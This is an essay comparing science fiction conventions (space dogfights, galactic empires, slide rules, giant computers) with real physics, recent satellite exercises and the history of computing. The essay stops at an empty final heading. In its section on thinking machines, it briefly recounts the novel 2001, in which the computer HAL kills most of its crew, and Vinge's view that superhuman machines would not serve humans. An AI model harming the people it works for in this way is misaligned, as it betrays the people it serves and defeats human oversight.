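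Devereaux compares the question with the long-running argument about whether missiles have made aircraft carriers obsolete. Almost none of the weapons involved have seen much use in a war at sea between major powers. China has invested heavily in missiles to keep American carriers away, but is also building its own carriers. The United States has the largest carrier fleet and is developing the kind of missile that supposedly makes carriers obsolete. Naval experts cannot settle what a war in 2035 would look like, so Devereaux doubts that novelists know much about one in 2350.

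He also questions the common claim that nothing can hide in space. A warm ship is detectable, but it may still go unnoticed. Astronomers are still finding large asteroids in the solar system, and a ship that sent its heat away from the enemy might be mistaken for an asteroid. A ship might also confuse an enemy's sensors enough to make a shot from 100,000 miles (about 160,000 kilometres) miss.

At that distance, a target's chance of dodging depends heavily on the weapon. By a rough calculation, an unguided shell moving at 10 kilometres per second would take nearly four and a half hours to arrive. A target that changed its speed by just 1 metre per second when the gun fired would end up 16 kilometres from where the gunner had aimed, so even a large ship could dodge easily. A laser beam would arrive in about half a second, but the gunner would be seeing the target as it was half a second earlier,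 so the target would have about 1.1 seconds to move. Accelerating at 1 g, the acceleration of a falling object on Earth, it would shift by about 6 metres. This might save a craft 5 metres wide, but not a ship 200 metres long. Small craft might therefore have an advantage against lasers but not against shells, and guided missiles would change the comparison again.

Devereaux's criticism also applies to Weuve's description of space combat as a slow ballet, although Weuve presents it only as an extrapolation of current technology. The criticism does not make the X-wing more plausible, because although nobody knows how good sensors will be in 2350, a ten-degree turn at 7.7 kilometres per second will still need a delta-v of 1.3 kilometres per second.

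### "Dogfighting" satellites

On 18 March 2025, General Michael Guetlein, then the second most senior officer in the U.S. Space Force, told a defence conference that American commercial satellites had observed five objects "maneuvering in and out and around each other". He said, "That's what we call dogfighting in space." A Space Force spokesperson later told Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) that he meant Chinese exercises in low orbit in 2024, involving three Shiyan-24C experimental satellites and two others, Shijian-6 05A and 05B.

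Defense One's *China is practicing ‘dogfighting’ in space, Space Force says* (2025) notes that "dogfighting" normally refers to combat between fighter planes, and that its meaning in space is less clear. In a dogfight, each pilot tries to get into a position to shoot the other. The five satellites all belonged to China and moved in coordination, and Guetlein did not say that any of them had fired anything. In that respect, the maneuvers were closer to formation flying than to combat, although the skills involved are useful in combat.

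The motion was probably nothing like a dogfight either. Satellites can circle one another without using much fuel only if their orbits are almost identical, and they then drift past each other slowly. A satellite in low orbit that is 1 kilometre higher than its neighbour falls behind by a little over 9 kilometres on each trip round the Earth. The gap grows at about 6 kilometres per hour, a brisk walking pace, even though both satellites are moving at more than 27,000 kilometres per hour.

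Guetlein also had a reason to choose a dramatic word, because he was arguing that the Space Force needed new equipment, training and money. The manoeuvres were still real and potentially threatening, since a satellite that can approach another can inspect, jam or damage it. "Dogfighting" reasonably describes what Guetlein thought the Chinese were practising for, but it gives a misleading picture of how the satellites moved.

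Military satellites have become more active since then. In June 2026, Rocket Lab launched the satellite Puma on 24 hours' notice from the Space Force (TechNews, 2026). Puma took part in the Victus Haze exercise with Jackal-0004, a satellite built by True Anomaly. *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* (Dinner, 2026) called the result the Space Force's first "tactical intercept" of a target in orbit. Jackal's mission involved manoeuvring and photographing another spacecraft, according to Aviation Week's *True Anomaly Eyes Next Trials After Jackal's Victus Haze Outing* (2026); the intercept did not involve a collision.

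In the first week of September, the American military held its first exercise with real spacecraft manoeuvring in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits. General Stephen Whiting, who leads U.S. Space Command, said that a satellite in a predictable orbit is an easy target (U.S. Space Command, *Live-fly exercise advances maneuver warfare concepts*, 2026). Tingley (2026) used Guetlein's word, "dogfighting", in the headline *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space*, much as other headline writers had called Iron Dome a force field.

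Later that month, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States had deployed "on-orbit space control weapons". He did not describe them, so they could be anything from jammers to interceptors (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). In October, the United States accused Russia of deliberately moving a military satellite close to an American-registered one (Livingstone, 2026, *‘The West can’t stop me’*).

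These events make armed conflict between satellites more plausible than it seemed in 2020, but no more like *Star Wars*. Commanders want satellites to manoeuvre because orbits are so predictable, but propellant is still the main difficulty. In the 2024 debate, Benjamin Staats, an army space officer, argued that satellites should be able to keep manoeuvring to avoid threats and gain better positions. Roberts replied that occasional, well-timed manoeuvres would bring most of the benefits and use far less propellant. Refuelling in orbit would let satellites manoeuvre more often, but each turn would use as much propellant as before.

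### What a better engine would change

A turn takes less propellant when the engine's exhaust is faster, and engineers can increase exhaust speed. Ion engines, which use electricity to expel charged particles, already have exhaust about ten times as fast as a chemical engine's. Roberts says that NASA's Dawn probe used only about 85 kilograms of propellant for a year of continuous thrust. But the thrust was about equal to the weight of a few sheets of paper, and a ten-tonne fighter with such an engine would need years to make a ten-degree turn in low orbit.

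A space fighter would need an engine with both fast exhaust and strong thrust. A ten-tonne craft accelerating at 1 g with an exhaust speed of 300 kilometres per second would use less than half a percent of its mass on the ten-degree turn. Its exhaust would carry away about 15 gigawatts, as much as fifteen large nuclear reactors generate. If even 1 percent of that power heated the craft, it would have to shed 150 megawatts without melting. Nobody knows how to build such an engine, but no law of physics forbids it.

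Weuve gives a good reason not to be too sure about what engineers will never build. He remembers an old book about a submarine with a sled that hung underneath and felt for the sea floor. The idea was wrong, but "perfectly logical" for someone who had never heard of sonar.

Still, the imaginary fighter could not bank in a vacuum. It would have to point its exhaust sideways and push for more than two minutes to turn ten degrees. At 9 g, about the most a trained fighter pilot can briefly withstand, the turn would take 15 seconds. With this engine, the return trip to the mothership would take little fuel, so a reusable fighter might be worth building. But an uncrewed craft with the same engine could accelerate much harder, as many missiles already do, and would outmanoeuvre a crewed fighter.

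## Galactic empires and the far future

Many of the space battles in mid-century science fiction take place in a galactic empire, a single state with thousands or millions of inhabited planets. The setting was so common that Donald Wollheim put it at the centre of his outline of the genre's shared future. Nobody alive will see whether such an empire ever exists, but in that shared future people would have taken the first steps towards it by now, and some of the other predictions can be checked with simple arithmetic.

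### Wollheim's eight stages

Wollheim (1971), in *The Universe Makers*, divided this shared future into eight stages, which he called a "cosmogony of the future".

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | People explore and settle the Moon and planets |
| 2 | The first ships reach other stars and found colonies |
| 3 | Trade, alliances and conquest join the worlds into an empire |
| 4 | The empire flourishes, with adventure at its edges |
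| 5 | It declines and falls |
| 6 | Its worlds sink into barbarism and lose touch with one another |
| 7 | A permanent galactic civilization replaces it |
| 8 | Humanity seeks the secrets of creation and challenges God |

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Galactic Empires* calls the rise and fall in stages three to five of Wollheim's scheme the genre's "central myth". Wollheim put the scheme together from other people's stories. According to Literariness, the shared timeline drew on Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories and on earlier work by E. E. "Doc" Smith, Edmond Hamilton and Olaf Stapledon, and later writers such as Poul Anderson and Ursula K. Le Guin refined it. Robert Heinlein had already given his own stories a common timeline. According to the encyclopedia's *Future Histories*, John W. Campbell printed Heinlein's chart of it in *Astounding* in February 1941 and apparently coined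 the term "future history" for it.

Wollheim believed in at least the spirit of his scheme. "We are not going to end," he wrote, in a passage that C. N. Manlove's *Science Fiction: Ten Explorations* (1986) uses as an epigraph. This prediction can never be confirmed, because humanity could always end later.

The atomic bomb and the first satellites made the timeline easier to believe. Literariness says they seemed to confirm the genre's "prophetic power". But writers had learned about bombs and rockets from physicists and engineers, and there were no such experts on interstellar government.

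### Rome with spaceships

Asimov's Foundation stories, which ran in *Astounding* from 1942 to 1950, did most to establish the convention. They open in an empire that has lasted 12,000 years and rules nearly 25 million planets from Trantor, a planet-wide city near the galaxy's centre. The mathematician Hari Seldon has invented psychohistory, a science that predicts how very large populations will behave. He calculates that the empire will fall and that 30,000 years of barbarism will follow. He sets up a colony of scholars, the Foundation, at the galaxy's edge to shorten this period to 1,000 years.

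Asimov took this story from Edward Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776–1788). The outer provinces of his galactic empire break away first and become small warlike kingdoms. The Foundation preserves learning, as monasteries did, and controls its neighbours by presenting its technology as a religion. A brilliant general, Bel Riose, wins victories until a suspicious emperor recalls him, much as Justinian recalled Belisarius.

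In a 1983 introduction reproduced in Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures*, Asimov says he modelled his galactic empire "quite consciously on the Roman Empire" and "certainly imitated Edward Gibbon". He adds that the British Empire still seemed likely to last forever in 1942 but did not influence him. It had influenced an earlier writer, Robert W. Cole, whose 1900 novel extended Queen Victoria's empire to the stars.

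Other writers imitated Asimov or drew on Roman history directly. A. E. van Vogt based his Linn series on the most melodramatic part of that history. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* suggests he may have taken the material from Robert Graves's novel *I, Claudius*. Asimov detected "more than a whiff of the Foundation" in *Star Wars*. So when a declining galactic empire appears in fifty books, many of them are repeating Gibbon's account of Rome.

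A forecaster would also reasonably look to history for evidence about large states, but would want a base rate from many empires, including those that novelists haven't used as models. Even Rome is a poor match for Asimov's timescale. The Roman Empire lasted about 1,500 years, from the first emperor to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, which is an eighth as long as Asimov's galactic empire.

### What the empire gave writers

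The solar system has only one planet where people can walk without a spacesuit, but the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so a writer can add as many Earth-like planets as the plots require. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the galactic empire "a necessary invention" because it let writers confront ordinary human characters with any society or form of life they could imagine. A planet of telepaths could appear in one issue and a planet without metal in the next. The empire explained why both had human inhabitants and how the hero got there. Once readers knew the convention, writers could leave that explanation out.

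The empire also let writers reuse old plots. Its lawless frontier, usually called "the rim", served as the Wild West, with freelance starship pilots in place of gunfighters. Writers could set stories of palace intrigue and rebellious provinces nearer the centre.

Few science fiction writers who imagined galactic empires worked out how anyone would govern so many worlds. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* says most left the galaxy either disorganized or in vague harmony, and that its politics were very often the American system on a larger scale. In Asimov's *The Stars, Like Dust* (1951), the characters search for a document powerful enough to bring down a tyranny, which turns out to be the US Constitution. Asimov later disowned this subplot and said H. L. Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, had pressed him to include it.

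Writers of galactic empires changed manners as little as politics. *Science Fiction: The Cloudy Crystal Ball*, an essay in Scientific American, mocks the "Eisenhower-era social arrangements" of 1950s galactic empires, whose heroes still smoke cigarettes. In the first Foundation book, men hold nearly every important position, women hardly speak, politicians smoke cigars and nobody uses a computer. The share of American adults who smoked cigarettes fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to less than 12 percent in 2021. That decline took less than sixty years, about half a percent of the time Asimov's empire had lasted.

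A story set among strange planets is easier to follow if the characters behave like people the reader knows. The cigars in Asimov's stories therefore don't show that he expected people to smoke them in the distant future.

### The first stage

Forecasts of Wollheim's first stage gave dates that people can check. A chart in Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) put landings on other planets around 1980 and colonies around 2000. The 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Clarke wrote with Stanley Kubrick, shows a large Moon base and a crewed voyage to Jupiter. Some of this optimism came from assuming that travel speeds would keep rising as they had from trains to jets to rockets.

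Engineers were optimistic too. In August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing crew returned, the rocket designer Wernher von Braun presented a plan to land people on Mars in 1982. Although he proposed that date partly to win funding, he knew more about rockets than any novelist did.

Nobody has set foot on another planet, and the last people to visit the Moon left in December 1972. Space Daily's *As of September 2026, humanity has two continuously crewed space stations* (2026) names the International Space Station and China's Tiangong, which crews have occupied continuously since 2022. Both orbit a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, while Mars never comes closer than about 55 million kilometres. If the International Space Station retires around 2030 before its replacements are ready, Tiangong could be the only permanently inhabited outpost in space.

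In September 2026, the website Who Is In Space listed ten people in space. It counted 781 people who had flown there as of April, an average of about twelve a year since Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961. Wall (2026) reports in *Pakistani astronaut becomes 1st international visitor to China's Tiangong space station (photos)* that Muhammad Zeeshan Ali became the station's first foreign visitor on 25 November.

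The United States now hopes to land people on the Moon again in 2028. *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026) reports that NASA will wait for test results before choosing between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. The next test flight, Artemis III, is due in 2027 but will go only to Earth orbit, and in October it still had no firm launch date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). NASA also intends to establish a "long-term presence" on the Moon (Beckinger, 2026, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*). If crews take turns there, the base will be more like today's space stations than the domed towns of science fiction magazines.

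This record counts against Clarke's dates but is weaker evidence about the later stages, because a delay of 50 or even 500 years hardly affects a forecast of an empire many thousands of years away.

The delay matters more for the scheme's assumption that people will settle a place once they can reach it. Antarctica is warmer than Mars and has air, water and regular flights, and people have lived there year-round for decades. Yet nearly all of them are scientists and support staff who go home after a season or a year. A ban on mining is part of the reason, so the comparison isn't exact, but Antarctica shows that an outpost can last a long time without becoming a colony.

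### An order from Trantor

A galactic emperor would have trouble sending orders, because nothing known travels faster than light, and light takes roughly 50,000 years to get from the centre of the galaxy to the edge of its bright disc. The empire in Asimov's Foundation was 12,000 years old when Hari Seldon predicted its fall. A radio message sent from the centre when the empire was founded would have travelled only about a quarter of the way to the rim by then.

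Asimov had his ships jump through "hyperspace", which takes almost no time, because the plot requires faster-than-light travel. Without it, Trantor could not tax the galaxy's outer worlds, and the emperor could not recall Bel Riose in time to matter.

If messages could not travel faster than light, a ruler willing to wait a century for each reply could govern worlds up to 50 light-years away. About 2,000 stars lie within that distance, or one in every 50 million in the galaxy.

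Someone may yet find a way around the light-speed limit. Relativity does not allow a ship to accelerate past it, but in 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a distortion of space that would carry a ship faster than light without breaking Einstein's equations. It would need a large amount of negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce. Under relativity, faster-than-light signals could also send messages into the past. A writer can reasonably assume that a future civilization has solved these problems, but a forecaster would have to assign that assumption a probability, and an empire that depends on it could not be more probable than the assumption itself.

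Empires have survived slow messages before. In the seventeenth century, Spanish officials in Manila could wait two years or more for an answer from Madrid, and Spain kept the Philippines for over 300 years. But those officials expected to live to read the reply. An official on the galaxy's rim would wait 100,000 years for a reply from Trantor, longer than any government or written language has lasted. Rulers who lived for millions of years might manage, but they would hardly be the ordinary humans of these stories.

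The light-speed limit also does not stop people from spreading through the galaxy without an empire. Ships travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross its disc in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Known physics therefore permits Wollheim's second stage but not an empire run like Rome. Some writers have built stories around the limit. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites Alastair Reynolds, whose Inhibitors series has immense time lags because its ships cannot travel faster than light.

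### Two percent a year for 8,200 years

Physics also limits how long an economy can keep growing as modern ones do. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, assumes that the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have multiplied by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times as large as it is today. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

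Karnofsky adapted the argument from the economist Robin Hanson. In a version quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, Hanson assumed that the economy doubles every fifteen years, which would multiply it by 10^200 in 10,000 years. Energy use would reach its limits sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use grew about 2 percent a year, it would require the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years. Long before that, in a little over 400 years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water.

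The usual objection is that growth need not use more matter, since a better song can be worth more than a worse one without using more atoms. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky replies with deliberately wild assumptions. He imagines that one second of bliss is worth as much as the world's current annual output, that a person could live a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living that year. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach even this total in 9,150 years. He overstates the number of seconds in a year by a factor of ten, but correcting the error brings the date forward by only a little over a century.

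Karnofsky says he is not offering a mathematical proof, and his argument has a further weakness. Economists can compare output in 2025 and 2026 because people buy mostly the same things in both years. Nobody knows how to compare today's output with the output of people who want entirely different things, so "3 × 10^70 times as large" may not mean much. The energy calculation avoids this problem because a joule is the same in any century.

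If steady growth has to stop, Karnofsky sees three main possibilities. Growth could fade into stagnation, a catastrophe could cause a collapse, or growth could speed up until it hits its limits, perhaps because people learn to copy human minds or build sufficiently advanced AI. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years. He thinks growth is more likely to speed up than stagnate because it has accelerated over the long run, but this conclusion also depends on extending a trend.

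Asimov's empire fits the stagnation case well. If each of its 25 million planets were as rich as the Earth is today, its economy would be 25 million times the size of ours. Growing at 2 percent a year, our economy would reach that size in about 860 years, so the empire could have spent most of its 12,000 years hardly growing. Asimov does describe a stagnant empire, whose scholars rearrange old knowledge instead of discovering anything new, and Karnofsky's calculation does not rule out such an empire.

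The American manners are harder to explain. They belonged to a society that was changing unusually fast and had adopted cars, films and mass cigarette smoking within about fifty years. Writers who combined these manners with a static Roman economy had to assume that the change would stop at about 1950. A society might stay much the same for thousands of years, as ancient Egypt did in some respects, but we have no particular reason to expect such a society to resemble America in the 1950s.

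### Settings nobody can check

Orson Scott Card had to revise *Ender's Game* when the Warsaw Pact dissolved, but no event in Asimov's lifetime could have made him revise the fall of Trantor. Even if the empire had begun when the first story appeared in 1942, it would not be 12,000 years old until about the year 13,942. Because events can't show writers whether a far-future setting was right, it can stay in use indefinitely if it remains popular with readers.

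Physics can still contradict a setting long before its date arrives, but there is no comparable theory for predicting governments or families that far ahead. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the traveller goes more than thirty million years into the future and finds a huge, dull red Sun over a dying Earth. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Far Future* explains that writers of the time underestimated how long the Sun would last because they misunderstood the source of its heat. Physicists later found that nuclear fusion powers the Sun, which should be only about 0.3 percent brighter in thirty million years.

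The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also describes the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak's distinction between the "future of prophecy" and the "future of destiny". Images of the future of prophecy warn people about the results of what they are doing now. Images of the future of destiny show an ultimate future, in which present concerns usually no longer matter and the world may have changed beyond understanding. Galactic empires are set as far ahead as many futures of destiny, but the Encyclopedia says they only "perpetuate and magnify" the history people already know.

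*Last and First Men* (1930), by the British writer Olaf Stapledon, covers two billion years and eighteen human species, of which ours is the first. Some of the later species are enormous brains, and another can fly. The last species has eyes the colour of topaz, emerald and ruby, and its two original sexes have divided into many sub-sexes.

In his preface, Stapledon calls the book "an essay in myth creation" and says it can't claim to be true prophecy. He expects much to happen "of which no hint is yet discoverable", and warns readers that the book may soon look ridiculous.

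The early chapters of Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) cover a future near enough for him to check himself. They include a war between Britain and France, which were allies when war broke out in Europe in 1939. They also include a war between Russia and Germany, which did happen in 1941, and a later chapter about the rivalry between America and China looks more impressive now than it did in 1930. Read generously, these last two are correct guesses among many wrong ones.

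The chance that all eighteen of Stapledon's human species will appear as described is practically zero, because so many separate details would have to be right. His general claim, that humanity will not stay the same for two billion years, is much more likely to hold, since our species is only about 300,000 years old. Over 12,000 years, or roughly 480 generations, natural evolution would probably leave people looking much as they do now, so Asimov could reasonably keep human bodies unchanged unless people began to redesign themselves. Stapledon's later species do redesign themselves, which could make large changes possible in far less time than natural evolution would need.

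Magazine writers borrowed Stapledon's enormous timescale more readily than his changed humans, who are harder to use in a plot because a reader can't easily tell what a being with a dozen sexes wants or fears. Around 1970, the novelist Harry Harrison planned an anthology called *The Year 2,000,000* as a companion to his collection *The Year 2000*. He abandoned it because too few writers sent him suitable stories.

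## What the stories missed about computers and thinking machines

What a convention leaves out can also mislead readers. In *Second Foundation* (1953), Isaac Asimov's characters plan trips through hyperspace with slide rules, which Reactor calls "part of the charm". A slide rule is a ruler with a sliding middle strip, marked so that the user multiplies numbers by adding lengths. Engineers stopped using them in the 1970s, when electronic calculators became cheap.

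Mid-century writers imagined a future with faster ships, bigger wars and talking robots. Most missed small, cheap computers and the networks that link them, and in several of the best-known settings no machine thinks better than people do.

### Slide rules and giant brains

*Future Reckoning* (James, 2025), an article for slide-rule enthusiasts, lists calculating devices in the stories of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. James thinks these writers usually went only one step beyond the technology they knew. One of Asimov's characters uses an "Analytical Rule", which is far more advanced than a slide rule. The hero of Heinlein's *Have Space Suit—Will Travel* (1958) owns a slide rule that readers could have bought that year, and his father thinks people who can't use one should not vote. Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* uses what looks like a pilot's slide rule.

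Writers who did imagine computers tended to make them enormous. In a 1944 story by Paul MacNamara, a "super-adding machine" stands more than five stories tall. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers*, A. E. van Vogt imagined one the size of a building, and Lloyd Biggle Jr. imagined one the size of a planet that governs the galaxy. In a novel by John Wyndham, programs are still on punched cards in 2044. Howard Fast's "The Martian Shop" (1959) presents a computer that fits into a six-inch cube as beyond any foreseeable human technology, although an engineer at Texas Instruments had built the first integrated circuit the year before.

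In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), set in 2075, a single computer runs the Moon's telephones, air, water and much of its payroll. In *The computer in science fiction* (1984), the novelist Michael Kurland thought it more likely that every house would have two or three computers. He wrote that Heinlein was looking a century ahead and missed a change only ten years away.

Real computers filled rooms in the 1940s, and writers imagined even larger ones. When CBS used a UNIVAC computer to predict the result of the 1952 presidential election, the machine looked dull, so the network showed viewers a huge board with dials and blinking lights, according to Science Fiction Filmsite's *Promise of Science*. The giant computers of 1950s films appeared soon afterwards. Some of their flashing lights may come from that studio prop, much as the X-wing's turns come from old war films.

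Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, points out that writers of the 1940s and 1950s pictured the computer in two rather contradictory ways, as a vast bank of switches and vacuum tubes or as a brain small enough to fit in a robot's skull. Anyone who could build the small brain could also have built a pocket calculator, but few writers drew that conclusion. Asimov could ignore this for decades because he kept his robots in one series and his galactic empire in another. Ansible's *Dangerous Thoughts* notes that the original Foundation trilogy has no robots or artificial intelligence, and that Asimov did not join the two histories until 1982.

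Robots and giant computers were both useful in stories. A robot can talk, sulk and disobey, so it can be a character, and a hero can break into a giant computer or blow it up. A chip in a thermostat gives a novelist very little to work with. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says writers were so preoccupied with the robot's dramatic possibilities that they hardly noticed the computer, and that they missed the transistor too.

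### The payphones in Neuromancer

Even writers who wrote about computer networks could fail to foresee mobile phones. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) follows a hacker who connects his nervous system to a worldwide network called cyberspace, a word Gibson had coined two years earlier. Ploughshares' *The Familiarity—and Unfamiliarity—of William Gibson’s Neuromancer* points out that the hacker also owns a pocket computer. But nobody in the novel has a mobile phone, and in one of its best-known scenes, a row of payphones rings in sequence with an artificial intelligence on the line.

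Gibson has explained this in several ways. In an interview quoted by Boing Boing (2004), he said that he could not have foreseen mobile phones, and that they would have seemed corny, like the wrist radios in the *Dick Tracy* comic strip. In The Varsity's *William Gibson overdrive* (2010), he doubted that anybody could have read a novel from 1980 that included the phones of 2010. Boing Boing's *William Gibson explains why science fiction writers don't predict the future* (2012) quotes him as saying that few of his rivals were paying attention to digital technology in the early 1980s.

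The absence of mobile phones is only partly a matter of foresight. A writer who expected them might still have left them out if they would have seemed corny or made the book unreadable. They would also have spoiled the scene in which a row of payphones ring as the hero walks past, since a call to his own phone would be much less eerie.

Michael Rogers's account in *Cellphones and Science Fiction* suggests that writers also simply overlooked some technologies. Rogers was Newsweek's technology writer, yet he "pretty much missed" mobile phones in a near-future novel he published in 1987, four years after they went on sale. In 1989 a good one still cost about $3,000, so it was easy to see them as toys for the rich.

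An omission can look deliberate to later readers. In *The Sky Above The Port*, Gibson (2004) sympathizes with a bright thirteen-year-old who, twenty pages into *Neuromancer*, wants to know why its city doesn't allow cell phones.

Unlike most science fiction writers, Gibson foresaw that a worldwide network would matter, but he doesn't claim to have foreseen the Internet. In Michigan Public's *William Gibson Says Today's Internet Is Nothing Like What He Envisioned*, he says the real Internet is mostly "utterly banal and silly stuff".

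### Giving the hero something to do

A stronger reason for writers to keep powerful computers out of adventure stories was that a machine smarter than the hero could do the hero's job.

In Heinlein's *Starman Jones* (1953), the starship's computer gives its answers in binary, which a crew member has to convert before entering them into the controls. The mathematical tables are on paper. DD-B (2007), in *Book Note*, calls this "remarkably stupid" and points out that Charles Babbage designed his mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century to produce such tables by itself. But the plot depends on the computer not storing these tables. The hero, a farm boy with a perfect memory, has memorized the books, so when the ship is lost and the books are missing, only he can get everyone home.

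Other writers included a capable machine and then got rid of it. The computer fails in Clarke's "Into the Comet" (1960), and the crew saves itself with abacuses. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew, and the surviving astronaut has to disconnect it. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a machine looks after a whole planet for thousands of years, then leaves when it realizes that its people can no longer do anything for themselves.

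Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set in a society that bans thinking machines. Humanity rebelled against them more than 10,000 years before the story begins, and its scripture still includes the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Specially trained people called Mentats do the calculating, and starship navigators take a drug that lets them foresee a safe course. The ban therefore gives several characters their jobs and gives noble families a reason to fight over the only planet that produces the drug. James found no calculators anywhere in Herbert's work.

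Herbert at least saw that he needed to explain why his setting had no thinking machines, and he explained it with a ban. As a forecast, this would require the ban to be extremely durable. If the chance of someone breaking it for good were 0.1 percent each year, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. For even odds of lasting that long, the yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 14,000, across an empire of many planets where cheaters would gain a large advantage.

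### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science, thought that superhuman machines posed a problem for any honest writer, whatever the plot. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

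Part of Vinge's argument came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which could design better ones still. Vinge thought Good had described this runaway process correctly but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

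If a novelist tries to work out the next few centuries step by step, at some point they will have to include machines that are more intelligent than people. From then on, the machines make the important decisions, and the novelist would need a mind as good as theirs to say what they decide. Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had come up against "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put such unknowable futures millions of years away, but now even an interplanetary empire, let alone a galactic one, seemed to belong to beings no human writer could understand.

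Vinge had run into this problem in the 1960s, when he proposed a story about the first person with artificially increased intelligence. By his account, Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

In a later note on the essay, Vinge said that writers of space adventures had "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or keeping them away from the plot. He used several himself. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature prevent superhuman intelligence in much of the galaxy, including the region where most of the story takes place. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people pass through the crucial years in suspended time and come out to find everyone else gone. Someone cited one of them, Tunç Blumenthal, to Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people very powerful, but Vinge might not have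 had a story if Blumenthal had been more powerful.

Vinge's wall is less of an obstacle to forecasting than to fiction. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. A forecaster may need only the outcome, whereas a novelist has to describe how it comes about. Vinge also doesn't count the writers who felt blocked, and plenty of them went on writing about galactic empires. His argument can explain why they left out superhuman minds, but not why they kept slide rules in their stories, since a pocket calculator would have been easy for any novelist to understand.

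### Stories that got networks right

A few writers did much better. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" appeared in 1909, before the genre had a name. People in the story live alone in underground cells, rarely meet, and talk to one another through sound and pictures. A global machine supplies everything they need, including medical care, and civilization ends when it breaks down.

Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" is even closer to what happened. It appeared in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding*, so Leinster must have written it before the US Army unveiled ENIAC, a room-sized electronic computer, in February of that year. Every home in the story has a "logic" with a screen and keyboard, connected to central machines that store the world's knowledge. People use their logics to look things up, watch programmes, talk to one another and manage their accounts, and a built-in filter keeps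 unsuitable material from children. Then a faulty logic starts answering any question from anyone. Franklin considers the story an accurate picture of how computers would look and work in the 1990s.

In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a government uses a national network to track its citizens. The hero changes his identity by altering his records over the telephone and releases a self-spreading program called a "tapeworm" that makes the government's secrets public. Researchers at Xerox who built self-spreading programs a few years later called them "worms" after the novel.

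Some stories also featured pocket devices. The one in Frederik Pohl's *The Age of the Pussyfoot* (1965–66) combines a telephone, credit card, alarm clock, reference library and secretary, and dispenses drinks. In a section of *Foundation* he wrote in 1950, Asimov gave a character a pocket calculator, and by 1959 he was using the phrase "pocket computer". He admitted that he had no idea what was inside. According to Smithsonian magazine's *If Isaac Asimov Had Named The Smartphone*, he said "I think it's a very clever cockroach" to a NASA audience in 1985.

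These forecasts were successes, and Leinster's is too detailed for vague wording to explain it. But successes and failures often appeared together. In Heinlein's 1948 novel *Space Cadet*, everyone has a pocket phone, yet there are also slide rules. A reader in 1946 had no way to tell that Leinster's comedy was a better guide than the robots and starships in other stories, and other writers did not treat it as one. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it a "one-off", while the galactic empire became a convention.

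One possible reason is that networks let people stay at home, and an adventure story needs them to go somewhere. Forster's plot depends on a young man who insists on leaving.

### Thinking machines before starships

Donald Wollheim's outline of science fiction's shared future started with settlements on the Moon and planets, and none of its eight stages was the invention of a thinking machine. By late 2026, however, more than a billion people were using AI and AI systems had proved major theorems, but nobody lived beyond Earth orbit.

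Robotics also developed in a different order than in the stories. Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie" (1940), is about a robot nursemaid that can run, play hide-and-seek and rescue a child but can't speak. Real machines could hold a fluent conversation long before anyone would have trusted one to look after a child.

Science fiction writers tended to overestimate the number of jobs in space partly because they underestimated computers and other electronics. In his 1945 paper on communications satellites, Clarke gave his relay stations living quarters for a crew and regular supply rockets. At the time, a large radio station needed people to keep it running. Reliable electronics later did this work without air, food or a journey home, which removed one of the main reasons for sending people into space.

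Writers who imagined giant computers deserve some credit. Today's largest AI systems run in buildings full of processors, and people reach them through phones. Leinster's home logics, which connected to central machines, match this better than the lone giant brain or the robot does.

### The genre's mistake or everyone's

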